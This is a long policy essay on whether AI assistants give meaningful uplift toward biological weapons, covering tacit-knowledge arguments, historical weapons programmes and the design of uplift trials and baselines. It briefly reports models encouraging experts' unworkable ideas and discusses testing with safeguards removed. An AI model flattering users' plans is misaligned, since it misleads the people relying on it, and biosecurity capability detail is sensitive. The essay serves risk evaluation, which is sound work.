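The trial is good evidence that a model's test score can overstate how much the model helps users, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap between AI and search in a laboratory. Participants made one decision about a written scenario, so they couldn't try the advice and return with the result. Search also works unusually well for ordinary medicine, because health services publish clear pages for the public and most people already know when a symptom is frightening. Few institutions publish such pages about troubleshooting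 a virology experiment.

### Whether better models solve the problem

The usual reply is that newer models make fewer mistakes. If the advice is nearly always right, it matters less that the user cannot spot the mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how this would work. Let a be the chance that the model's first answer is right, d the chance that the user notices when it is wrong, and r the chance that a user who notices can then put it right. The chance of getting through one step is

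a + (1 − a) × d × r

Suppose r is 0.5, and that a novice notices 10% of errors while an expert notices 80%. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the novice completes the step 62% of the time and the expert 76%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they complete it about 95% and 97% of the time. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strong against an unreliable model and weak against a very reliable one. The calculation also assumes that the novice asks the right question.

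There is some evidence that models are moving in this direction. Torres said that models released after his group's study seemed less likely to invent one kind of plausible but wrong answer that had misled participants. This was his impression, and his group was planning a follow-up trial. Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that such inventions would "likely disappear" as developers improved their models, but in May 2026 Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's evaluators still found them regularly.

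Supporters also expect newer models to need less skilful prompting, which would help with the first two difficulties in the Oxford trial. Follow-up questions from the model can bring out a symptom the user didn't think to mention, and a model that can interpret photographs relies less on the user's description. There is less evidence for this expectation. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether AI helps people with laboratory experience or "AI power users" most, so prompting skill may still matter a good deal.

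Errors of judgement may be harder to remove than errors of fact. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of its limited judgement. Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the company's models often encouraged and elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator noted that Mythos, among the company's most capable models, recommended steps "which would actually guarantee failure". An expert may still recognise a bad idea despite the encouragement, but a novice needs the assistant to point out the mistake.

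## The case that laboratory skill, not information, is the obstacle

Even if an AI assistant's advice were always right, its user would still have to carry it out by hand, on living material that can die or become contaminated. Some biosecurity scholars and laboratory practitioners expect most would-be attackers to fail at this step, so they worry less about how easily people can find instructions.

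People who see laboratory skill as the obstacle agree with the availability argument that facts are not scarce. Abi Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* (2026) that scientists have published protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for most of the relevant techniques. But people who make the skill argument are calm for a different reason. They think instructions are not enough, whatever the source.

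The argument from skill is in tension with the argument that the information is already available. If following public instructions takes know-how that the instructions leave out, then Google lacks something useful, and an AI that supplied it would add risk. The argument from skill is therefore reassuring only as long as AI cannot teach that know-how.

### Polanyi and Collins

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes his best-known remark, that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Polanyi thought scientists similarly rely on learned practices and unstated standards as well as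 explicit methods.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or has not been, set out" in formulas, diagrams or words. This includes know-how that could be written down but hasn't been, as well as know-how that never could be. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much know-how is of the second kind.

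### Twenty years of sapphire

Collins's main example is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A small cylinder of sapphire rings like a bell when set vibrating, and the more slowly the vibrations die away, the higher its Q. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russians.

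The method is easy to describe. You hang the crystal from a loop of thread, pump out the air, set the crystal vibrating and time how long the vibrations last. But the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all draw energy from the crystal, so almost any mistake gives a reading that is too low.

In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group later tried 20 different ways of hanging a crystal that Chekhov had left them, and then learned from him that the crystal was poor. He returned in 1999 with another one. After another week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million, and within months one of the group had reportedly repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

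They had learned a good deal from watching him. He used a shorter thread than they did, and fine silk where they had used steel piano wire. He accepted a poorer vacuum on trial runs, which halved the waiting time. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days after they would have accepted the answer.

The Russians had published that a fatty film on the thread was important, and had suggested pork fat, but nobody could put the right amount into words. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin, which led to notebook entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

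This is good evidence that written instructions are sometimes not enough, even for professionals. The Glasgow physicists had proper equipment and a published account of the method, and they still needed help in person. But nearly everything they learned is now in writing, so much of it had gone unwritten only because nobody had noticed it. Collins also mentions an Australian group that briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, so personal contact may have been very helpful without being essential. The physicists were also trying to match the best measurement anyone had made, which is harder than learning a routine procedure.

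Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took them, because someone who expects a difficult experiment to work quickly may give up or decide that it is impossible. This information is easy to put into words, and an AI assistant could pass it on to a discouraged beginner.

### What text, video or an AI could pass on

Different kinds of tacit knowledge have to be taught in different ways. Unwritten tips are the easiest to convey, because text is enough once somebody writes them down. People leave them out because they want to keep a secret, because a journal allows too little space, or because they do not realise that others need to be told. A language model can gather tips from many obscure places, which is roughly how Jasper Götting explains language models' high scores on SecureBio's virology test.

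A trick that nobody has noticed will not be in any paper, so a model trained on papers would not have learned it. A video might capture it by accident. A film of Chekhov at work would have shown him passing the thread behind his ear, but a viewer could easily have thought the movement was irrelevant to the work.

Physical skills are hard to convey in text, and video shows a movement but not the force behind it. An AI watching through a camera might correct a wrong angle or a skipped step, but it could not feel how hard someone's thumb was pressing. The rest takes practice, and the amount varies a great deal. A skill that can't be put into words can still be fairly quick to learn, as riding a bicycle is for most children.

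Perceptual judgement means telling by sight, smell or touch whether something is right. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that with the band of grease on the crystal "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much". Collins thought that words, diagrams and photographs could not replace an expert pointing at the thing itself. An AI that can read images might do some of this pointing because, unlike a textbook, it can comment on the user's own photograph. It would need to have learned from examples of subtle errors, and it would miss cues such as the faint smell that Olvera says can reveal a contaminated culture. She writes that AI systems can give live video feedback on laboratory work but cites no test of how much this helps beginners.

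In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes communal knowledge, which a group creates by working together and no single member fully possesses. Neither text nor video can convey much of it. Because an AI can answer questions in several fields, it could stand in for a few specialists whom a lone worker lacks, but not for colleagues who have spent years getting used to one another and to the same equipment. How much this matters depends on whether the task needs a team.

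### Weapons programmes that had the instructions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling example comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute designed two biological weapons and sent them to other facilities for production, along with samples and extensive protocols. The staff at those facilities worked for the same state programme, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that they could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help. One facility, in Kazakhstan, took five years to achieve production. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

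Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes the wider case. It draws on interviews with former weapons scientists and compares five programmes, those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. In Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book, Philip Egert explains that it considers management as well as individual skill. Scientists solve problems by talking to one another and staying together long enough to learn from failure. Secret programmes tend to keep people apart and choose them for loyalty, and their leaders often make decisions out of fear. An earlier article, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme, for terrorists as well as states.

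Kathleen Vogel, who has often worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, criticizes the people who assess threats. According to Eden and colleagues, her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) shows that analysts concentrate on technical factors and leave out the social setting in which people use a technology. Such an analyst might count a laboratory's machines without asking whether anyone there had ever made them work together.

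Jefferson and colleagues made a similar complaint about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make biology easier to engineer. They identified five "myths" in discussions of it:

- The field is removing the need for skill, which helps terrorists.
- Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge and equipment.
- Cheap, made-to-order DNA will make dangerous agents easier to create.
- Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
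- Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

They meant that policy discussions rested on misleading assumptions and overlooked tacit knowledge, not that these statements are simply false or that there is no threat. Scientists at a workshop they held answered the first myth by analogy with aeroplanes. Engineers build aeroplanes from standard, well-understood parts, but this does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one. Standard parts remove the need for some skills and may create a need for others.

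Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos found in a companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), that six influential policy reports never used the term "tacit knowledge". They suspected that the idea was unwelcome both to promoters of synthetic biology, who were promising to make skill less important, and to institutions that exist to manage biosecurity risks.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans points out a weakness in the historical case in his contribution to Eden and colleagues. He admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but notes that it never says what would count as success. He writes that an accidental leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the corresponding weapon to the late 1980s. An army wants a weapon that has predictable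 effects and spares its own troops. A terrorist may not care about either, so a programme can fail by military standards and still be able to kill many people.

Hymans nevertheless calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". The Soviet transfers are strong evidence that instructions and samples may not be enough to reproduce an ambitious weapon, but much weaker evidence about the minimum skill a crude attack would need.

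### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff, but its attempt to make biological weapons failed. Olvera puts its wealth at about $1 billion and says that its team included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book estimates that the cult spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons, and says that it failed at every stage. The material that members released from a rooftop harmed nobody.

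Olvera blames a lack of practical judgement. The cult's specialists had no experience of the particular steps involved, so they could not tell that work which looked correct on paper would fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds organisational causes, such as the loss of know-how when the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

But Sandbrink attributed part of the cult's failure to missing information, because its lead scientist overlooked a basic distinction that ChatGPT later brought up readily. Some of the mistakes on Olvera's list also look like ones a knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out in a sentence. The cult lacked both practical experience and good advice, and it was badly run, so its failure cannot show whether inexperience or bad management would have stopped a better-advised group.

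One reader of Olvera's essay blamed the cult's failure on "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again, and contrasted it with another cult's less dramatic but more methodical attack in Oregon in 1984. That attack killed nobody, but it shows that a group with modest aims may need much less skill.

Exaggerating how easy such weapons are to make may also do harm. Egert notes that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons partly because its enemies kept saying the weapons were simple to produce.

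### What practitioners told Olvera

Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They described biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. Even pipetting, moving small, measured amounts of liquid, can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. A novice may follow the written protocol, ruin a delicate sample and have no idea why. Difficulties like this can cause failure at many steps.

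The reader who commented on Aum Shinrikyo had also worked with DNA and thought this "a slight exaggeration". The reader wrote that basic coordination and familiarity with the tool are enough for most samples, and that introductory chemistry courses already teach students to spot some of the measurement errors Olvera describes. Both accounts are impressions, and neither includes an estimate of how often a careful beginner fails.

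Two experts interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* estimated how many Americans have the resources and expertise to misuse published virus genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if the private sector is included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Both estimates are rough, but a gap of about a hundredfold suggests that even practitioners do not know how hard such misuse would be.

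Sharkey's estimate also weakens the argument from skill. He first estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people in universities had the technical ability and the equipment. He then cut that number to about a third, the share he thought would work out the approach from published protocols on their own. If an AI explained it to the others, his figure would roughly triple without anyone learning a new manual skill. The argument from skill therefore offers little reassurance about people who already have the skill and lack only the explanation, though it may be reassuring about novices.

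### Know-how that spreads online

James Revill and Jefferson, who co-wrote the "myths" paper, argued in 2014 that information and communications technology had partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) gives the example of the Journal of Visualized Experiments, which requires scientists to film their techniques, so viewers can watch procedures they once had to visit a laboratory to see. Revill and Jefferson thought the barrier changes as technology does, but they did not conclude that it had gone. They thought neglecting tacit knowledge distorts people's view of the threat.

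Sceptics reply that a video gives people only part of what a teacher would. Marris and colleagues criticise officials who write as though websites and ready-made kits could simply transfer tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that unconscious habits pass on only when people work side by side for a long time. That seems true of Chekhov's patience but less true of his choice of thread, which a good film would have shown. In any case, an attacker can watch laboratory videos without any AI, so the videos raise the baseline. They weaken the claim that amateurs cannot learn, but they are not evidence that a chatbot teaches amateurs more.

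### Skills that a model can put into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenge the argument from skill more directly. They argue safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. By their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once somebody can put it into words. They therefore divide the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and ask whether a model can give guidance on each.

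Part of Brent and McKelvey's evidence is the case of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he had no real scientific training and learned mostly online, but he managed complicated chemical work and solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory procedures involved in handling animal viruses.

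Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that amateurs cannot learn difficult technical work without a teacher. But he is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. His materials were also not alive, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends heavily on how unpredictably living organisms behave. Breivik had no language model, so if his case shows that a determined amateur can learn such work from the internet, it weakens the argument from skill but also strengthens the availability argument.

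Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The conversations are evidence that the models could describe the steps, but weaker evidence of what users could do with their help, because someone who can judge the answers is a poor stand-in for a novice who cannot.

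Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this kind of definition, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She writes that some analysts reduce tacit knowledge to "verbalizable techniques or laboratory tips" and leave out unconscious habits and the knowledge of teams. She adds that even error-free instructions would not give users laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust to local conditions.

Each side is right by its own definition of "tacit", so arguing over the word will do little to settle the dispute. They disagree about whether people with good instructions but no teacher succeed at laboratory work, and researchers can observe that. Active Site's 2025 laboratory study tested part of this question.

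In an earlier draft, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey add that existing tests overlook how much AI could help people who are already skilled. The sceptics partly agree with this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to check its suggestions in the laboratory.

### Skills that take weeks to learn

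In October 2026 SecureBio published Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written with four colleagues. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and say that people have lumped easy and difficult skills together under one name. They estimate how long each type takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
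| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that skills that take years to learn are a real barrier for novices, but they say the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. They argue that training material for these skills is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes. They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition.

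Jefferson and colleagues had cited the same competition in 2014 to argue the opposite. They thought the teams' experiences showed how hard the experiments were and how much students still needed instruction and a group's expertise. The graduates also had teachers. But SecureBio itself estimates that the basic techniques take weeks instead of days without supervision, which would delay a determined person more than stop one.

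Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could probably accept most of the table. Her Soviet example belongs in its lower rows, since the staff in Kazakhstan spent years adapting a process to a new site. The two sides disagree about which rows an attacker needs. She stresses that turning a biological agent into a weapon takes further stages, each requiring different skills. Outsiders can't easily check SecureBio's claim about the simplest route, because proving it by describing the route would mean publishing a guide.

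If SecureBio is right, a great many people already have the necessary hand skills, and biological attacks are rare for some other reason. Perhaps hardly any of these people want to carry one out. Or perhaps the few who do cannot work out what to do, in which case an AI that explains it could matter a good deal. The essay does not decide between these explanations, and it leaves the effect of AI to a follow-up.

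## What AI should be compared with

People who say "it's already on Google" are using a search engine as the baseline, usually without explaining why. Someone without the newest model might instead turn to a library, last year's model or a friend with a biology degree, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the same model looks dangerous or harmless.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so the word alone doesn't establish what AI should be compared with. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for what bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Developers also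 commit to stronger safeguards when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, but many of these thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI.

### Six candidates

Each baseline suits a different question:

- No internet: people have books and what they already know. Comparing AI with this shows how far information technology as a whole has changed what amateurs can do. The 1995 argument over bomb manuals was about a similar comparison, with the internet in the place of AI.
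- Search without AI: people can use any website, but the search engine returns only links. This tests the availability argument in its original form.
- Today's search, with AI-written answers above the links: this shows what a chatbot adds for someone who already has an ordinary browser.
- Tools fixed at a past date: this shows the total change since then, whoever caused it.
- An earlier model, or one whose weights anyone can download: this shows what a new release adds to the AI that people already have.
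- A human expert or tutor: this shows whether AI can replace help that used to depend on knowing the right person.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials and found that control groups vary widely. Some have only basic internet search or tools without AI, and others have human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that people always have some technology. Before AI coding assistants, for example, programmers had autocomplete.

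An internet baseline can include video or only written pages, and the choice affects the result. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports that both groups in Active Site's laboratory study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If researchers had allowed only written pages, novices would have lost a source they found very useful, and the study would have overstated the AI's benefit.

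### One result and five uplifts

Suppose researchers give a new model to 100 novices and 15 of them succeed at a laboratory task. The table compares this invented result with what similar people achieve using something else. The last column gives the number of people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Instead of the new model, people have | Successes per 100 | Ratio | Difference in percentage points | People needed per group |
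|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library | 2 | 7.5 | 13 | 70 |
| Search without AI | 8 | 1.9 | 7 | 320 |
| Search with AI answers | 13 | 1.15 | 2 | 4,700 |
| Last year's model | 14 | 1.07 | 1 | 19,500 |
| A human tutor | 30 | 0.5 | −15 | 120 |

The new model performs the same in every row. A journalist could truthfully write that it makes novices 7.5 times as likely to succeed, and the developer that it adds about 7% to what novices could do last year. Tools fixed at a past date don't need their own row. If the date is before chatbots, the figure would be about 8 in 100 every year, the same as for search without AI.

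A company about to release a model would most like to know the figure in the fourth row, but no realistic trial could measure it. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the median study had 110 participants. If researchers split 110 people evenly and 8% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 28% of the AI group would have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial comparing a new model with last year's would therefore usually find no significant uplift, even if the new model provided some.

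### How small steps add up

Suppose a company will release any model that raises novices' success rate by no more than a tenth over the previous model's. If 8 in 100 novices succeed with ordinary search, ten releases that each raise the rate by a tenth would bring it to about 21 in 100. Every release would have passed the company's test, but novices would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as with ordinary search.

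Ten releases can happen quickly. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's study, writes in a post for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Those models came from across the industry, but rivals' releases also count when a company compares its model with the best one already available.

One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, because each model seems only slightly riskier than the one it is compared with, and nobody notices how much the risk has grown overall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, warns of the same "ratcheting" effect when developers judge models only against other models.

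Changes to search can cause this drift even if no AI company chooses a lenient test. In the invented example, adding AI answers to the search page raises the baseline from 8 to 13, so the chatbot's uplift falls from 1.9 times to 1.15 times, even though the chatbot is no less capable and more people succeed overall. The claim that the information is "already on Google" is then more accurate, but partly because Google added an AI.

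A baseline fixed at a past date avoids the problem, and OpenAI has used one based on the tools of 2021. But after a few years every new model will far exceed it, including models worse than ones anyone can already download for free, so the comparison will do little to show whether a particular release matters. Today's volunteers may also differ from people in 2021. Even if researchers take AI away from them for a few weeks, they may already have learned some biology from a chatbot or be out of practice at searching without one.

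Another option is to reuse the results of an earlier internet-only group. Righetti says the Active Site study helped establish how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Later researchers could compare people using new models with that group if they kept the tasks and the type of recruit the same. But they would lose random assignment, and any change in the people, the teaching or the websites since 2025 would look like an effect of AI.

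### What a developer can control

The best argument for using the latest alternative as the baseline is that a developer can affect only what its own release adds. If 14 in 100 novices would succeed with a model that anyone can already download, and 15 would succeed with the new one, holding back the new model prevents at most one success per 100 attempts and denies everyone else its benefits. The developer didn't create the risk from the older model and can't remove it, so using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline would mean blaming the developer for other companies' decisions.

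This is a good argument when the older model has open weights, because nobody can recall them. It is much weaker when the same company developed both models and runs the older one only on its own computers. The company could strengthen the older model's safeguards or withdraw it, so it is partly responsible for the 14 successes too. If it counts only the increase from the older model to the new one, it is using its own past decisions as an excuse.

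The older model also has to be one the attacker could use. A more capable closed model may help him less than an open one if it refuses dangerous requests. If only 9 in 100 attackers would succeed using the older model with its safeguards on, and the new model would be released without safeguards, the right baseline for that release is 9, not 14.

Every developer can argue that its model adds little risk compared with the latest alternative. If each of five companies raises the success rate by one percentage point, each can correctly say that its contribution was small, although together they have raised it by five points. Pollution poses a similar problem, and regulators usually limit the total as well as each factory's share. Comparing a model with the latest alternative is reasonable for deciding whether to release it, but governments also need a fixed baseline to see how much the total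 risk has changed and whether other defences should improve.

Paskov and colleagues make a helpful distinction between a "control", the comparison group inside a study, and a "baseline", the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Researchers who run a trial with one control group can still compare its result with several baselines, as long as they say which is which.

### Keeping AI out of the internet-only group

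In 2023 search engines mostly returned lists of links, but a results page may now begin with an answer written by a language model. An internet-only group that sees such answers is using AI, so comparing it with a chatbot group would partly be comparing AI with AI.

Researchers can block the AI answers in search results, as Active Site did when it kept AI tools from its internet-only group. This is the right choice for testing whether AI does more than search, but fewer and fewer people search without AI answers. Blocking is also incomplete, since it removes the AI's answer from the top of the page but not the AI-written web pages below it. Leaving the answers on is more realistic and tells a developer more about the effect of releasing its own model, though the result will depend on which questions the search company's model answers that month. With enough money, the best solution would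 be to run one group with the answers and one without.

Some participants in an internet-only group may also use AI secretly, since they can open a chatbot at home. This hides uplift and makes the AI look safer. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, in which people who aren't given the drug usually can't get it. Suppose a fifth of the internet-only group in the invented example uses AI and becomes as successful as the AI group. The internet-only rate rises from 8% to 9.4%, and the measured ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Researchers would then need more than 500 people per group instead of 320.

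To keep the internet-only group from using AI, the interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the laboratory's network, monitoring the group and scheduling the two groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay and researchers can exclude their results. None of these measures stops a participant from asking a chatbot on a phone in the evening, and the problem gets worse the longer a trial lasts.

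### Time, pay and difficulty

An internet-only group can also set the baseline too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that this happens when people get too little time, poor tools or weak incentives, and that it makes the AI's risk look greater than it is. Even a perfectly randomised trial can have this problem if those conditions hold back people without an AI more than people with one.

A trial's time limit can change how much AI appears to help. Suppose that in the invented trial, 5 people with the AI and 1 with ordinary search have succeeded after one week, and 15 and 8 have succeeded after eight weeks. People with the AI would be five times as likely to succeed in a one-week trial, but only 1.9 times as likely in an eight-week trial. Which figure is more useful depends on how long an attacker would keep trying. Outsiders often can't tell how long participants had. One interviewee complained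 that company reports leave it unclear whether participants "have a day to do the task? A week?"

Volunteers have less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm, and it isn't clear in which direction this biases a trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) considers a highly dedicated actor who has only a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure. Most volunteers would give up sooner. AI might matter more to them than to such an actor if it mainly keeps people from getting discouraged, but less if it mainly helps people who keep asking questions. Paying volunteers a bonus for success brings their motivation closer to the actor's, but Paskov and colleagues note that it also gives the internet-only group a reason to cheat.

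A task that is too hard or too easy can hide uplift. If almost nobody can complete the task in the time allowed, both groups will score near zero, which hides any help the AI gave with the early stages. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when the task is too easy. If 96 in 100 people succeed with a search engine, even a perfect AI could add only 4. Several interviewees favoured scoring the steps of a task separately, which makes both effects less likely, but an AI that helps people through four of five steps may not have helped anyone finish.

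### How well participants use the AI

As in the Oxford medical trial, participants may get much less help from a model than it can give. Righetti reports that 40% of participants in the laboratory study never uploaded images, although an AI that can see a failed experiment might be better at diagnosing it. He adds that researchers need more data to know whether uploading images would have helped. An expert on uplift trials told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used such tools might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice.

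The obvious remedy is to train the participants. Most of the trial experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in safety tests should either receive training or already know the tools. But if only the AI group is trained, a lesson on asking a chatbot about a failed experiment may also teach that group something about experiments, and the lesson's effect would be attributed to the AI. Giving both groups the same training avoids this. Some participants also rely too much on the AI and forget that they can still search the web.

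How much training participants should get in using AI depends on what researchers want to know. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how skilled users are now with how skilled they will be a few years after a model's release. Later skill matters more for open-weight models, which will still be available when people have had years to practise.

Researchers also have to decide whether to switch the safeguards off. Participants in RAND's trial of attack planning ran into refusals, while OpenAI's trial used research versions of its model with weaker safeguards. A trial with safeguards on measures what the product gives an ordinary user, while one with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could do after getting round them, or with an open model that others have retrained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends testing both ways and reporting which is which. It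 also notes that removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores, because retraining a model to stop refusing can make it slightly worse at the task.

The model may even change during the trial. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the "exact same model" had begun to refuse more requests while the interviewee's team was preparing a study. If that happens halfway through a trial, the early and late participants have used different products, and the overall result doesn't accurately measure the effect of either.

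### What researchers have proposed

In his METR post, Righetti draws five lessons from the laboratory trial. The first is that a careful trial takes many weeks, but a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and using the results to check the quicker tests companies run on each release. This works only for closed models, because a company can tighten their safeguards after a bad result.

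His second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his cost figures for two well-known sets of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year. He also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. They could add an older model as a second baseline, though they would need more participants to compare the two models precisely.

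The third is that some of the most important trials, such as those on whether AI helps teams of experts design something new, will be much harder to run, so he wants researchers to start piloting them now. The fourth is that trials may underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, so policymakers should use other evidence too, and researchers should collect predictions before the results are known. The last is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because safeguards take months to build.

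Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. They suggested that researchers share a library of tasks and agree on standard comparison groups for common situations. A standard internet-only condition would be especially helpful in biology, because two teams can use the same name for groups that have access to different websites, different deadlines and different rules about AI answers.

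Other researchers want developers to decide in advance how much uplift counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The comparison group had the internet through a traditional search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the AI model. To count as material, an uplift had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve a plan they had written without it. The model gave no material uplift in biology by this test.

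Setting the test beforehand is an improvement because nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results, but choosing the threshold still takes judgement. The rule requires a difference of 10 percentage points. If researchers applied it to the invented success rates, the new model would meet the threshold when compared with a library but not with search without AI, even though nearly twice as many people succeed with the model as with search.

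The second comparison is also flawed. People revised their plans with the model on a second day, but no group spent that day revising without it, so the extra time may explain part of any improvement. Gupta and colleagues define the baseline as whatever people can achieve with other publicly available tools, which seems to include free chatbots, but their comparison group had none. The researchers expect to recalibrate their thresholds as "baseline capabilities improve". That would keep the test up to date, but small increases in risk could add up unless they also keep the old baseline.

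*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new claims that AI caused an effect. A result would count as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. For the comparison of 15 successes with 8, this would raise the number of people needed per group from about 320 to about 550. The stricter threshold is sensible for claims that AI improves productivity, where a false alarm and a missed effect do similar harm. In a safety trial, a missed effect could be far worse than a false alarm, and the stricter threshold makes missed effects more common unless the trial is also larger.

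*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts more weight on closely observing how people use the AI. It suggests about 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable starting point for detecting a kind of success that occurs about 1% of the time. A group that size gives researchers a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and they would need about 300 people for a 95% chance. One success wouldn't prove that the AI caused it, but a detailed record of that person's conversations and mistakes might show where the AI made a difference, which an average would hide.

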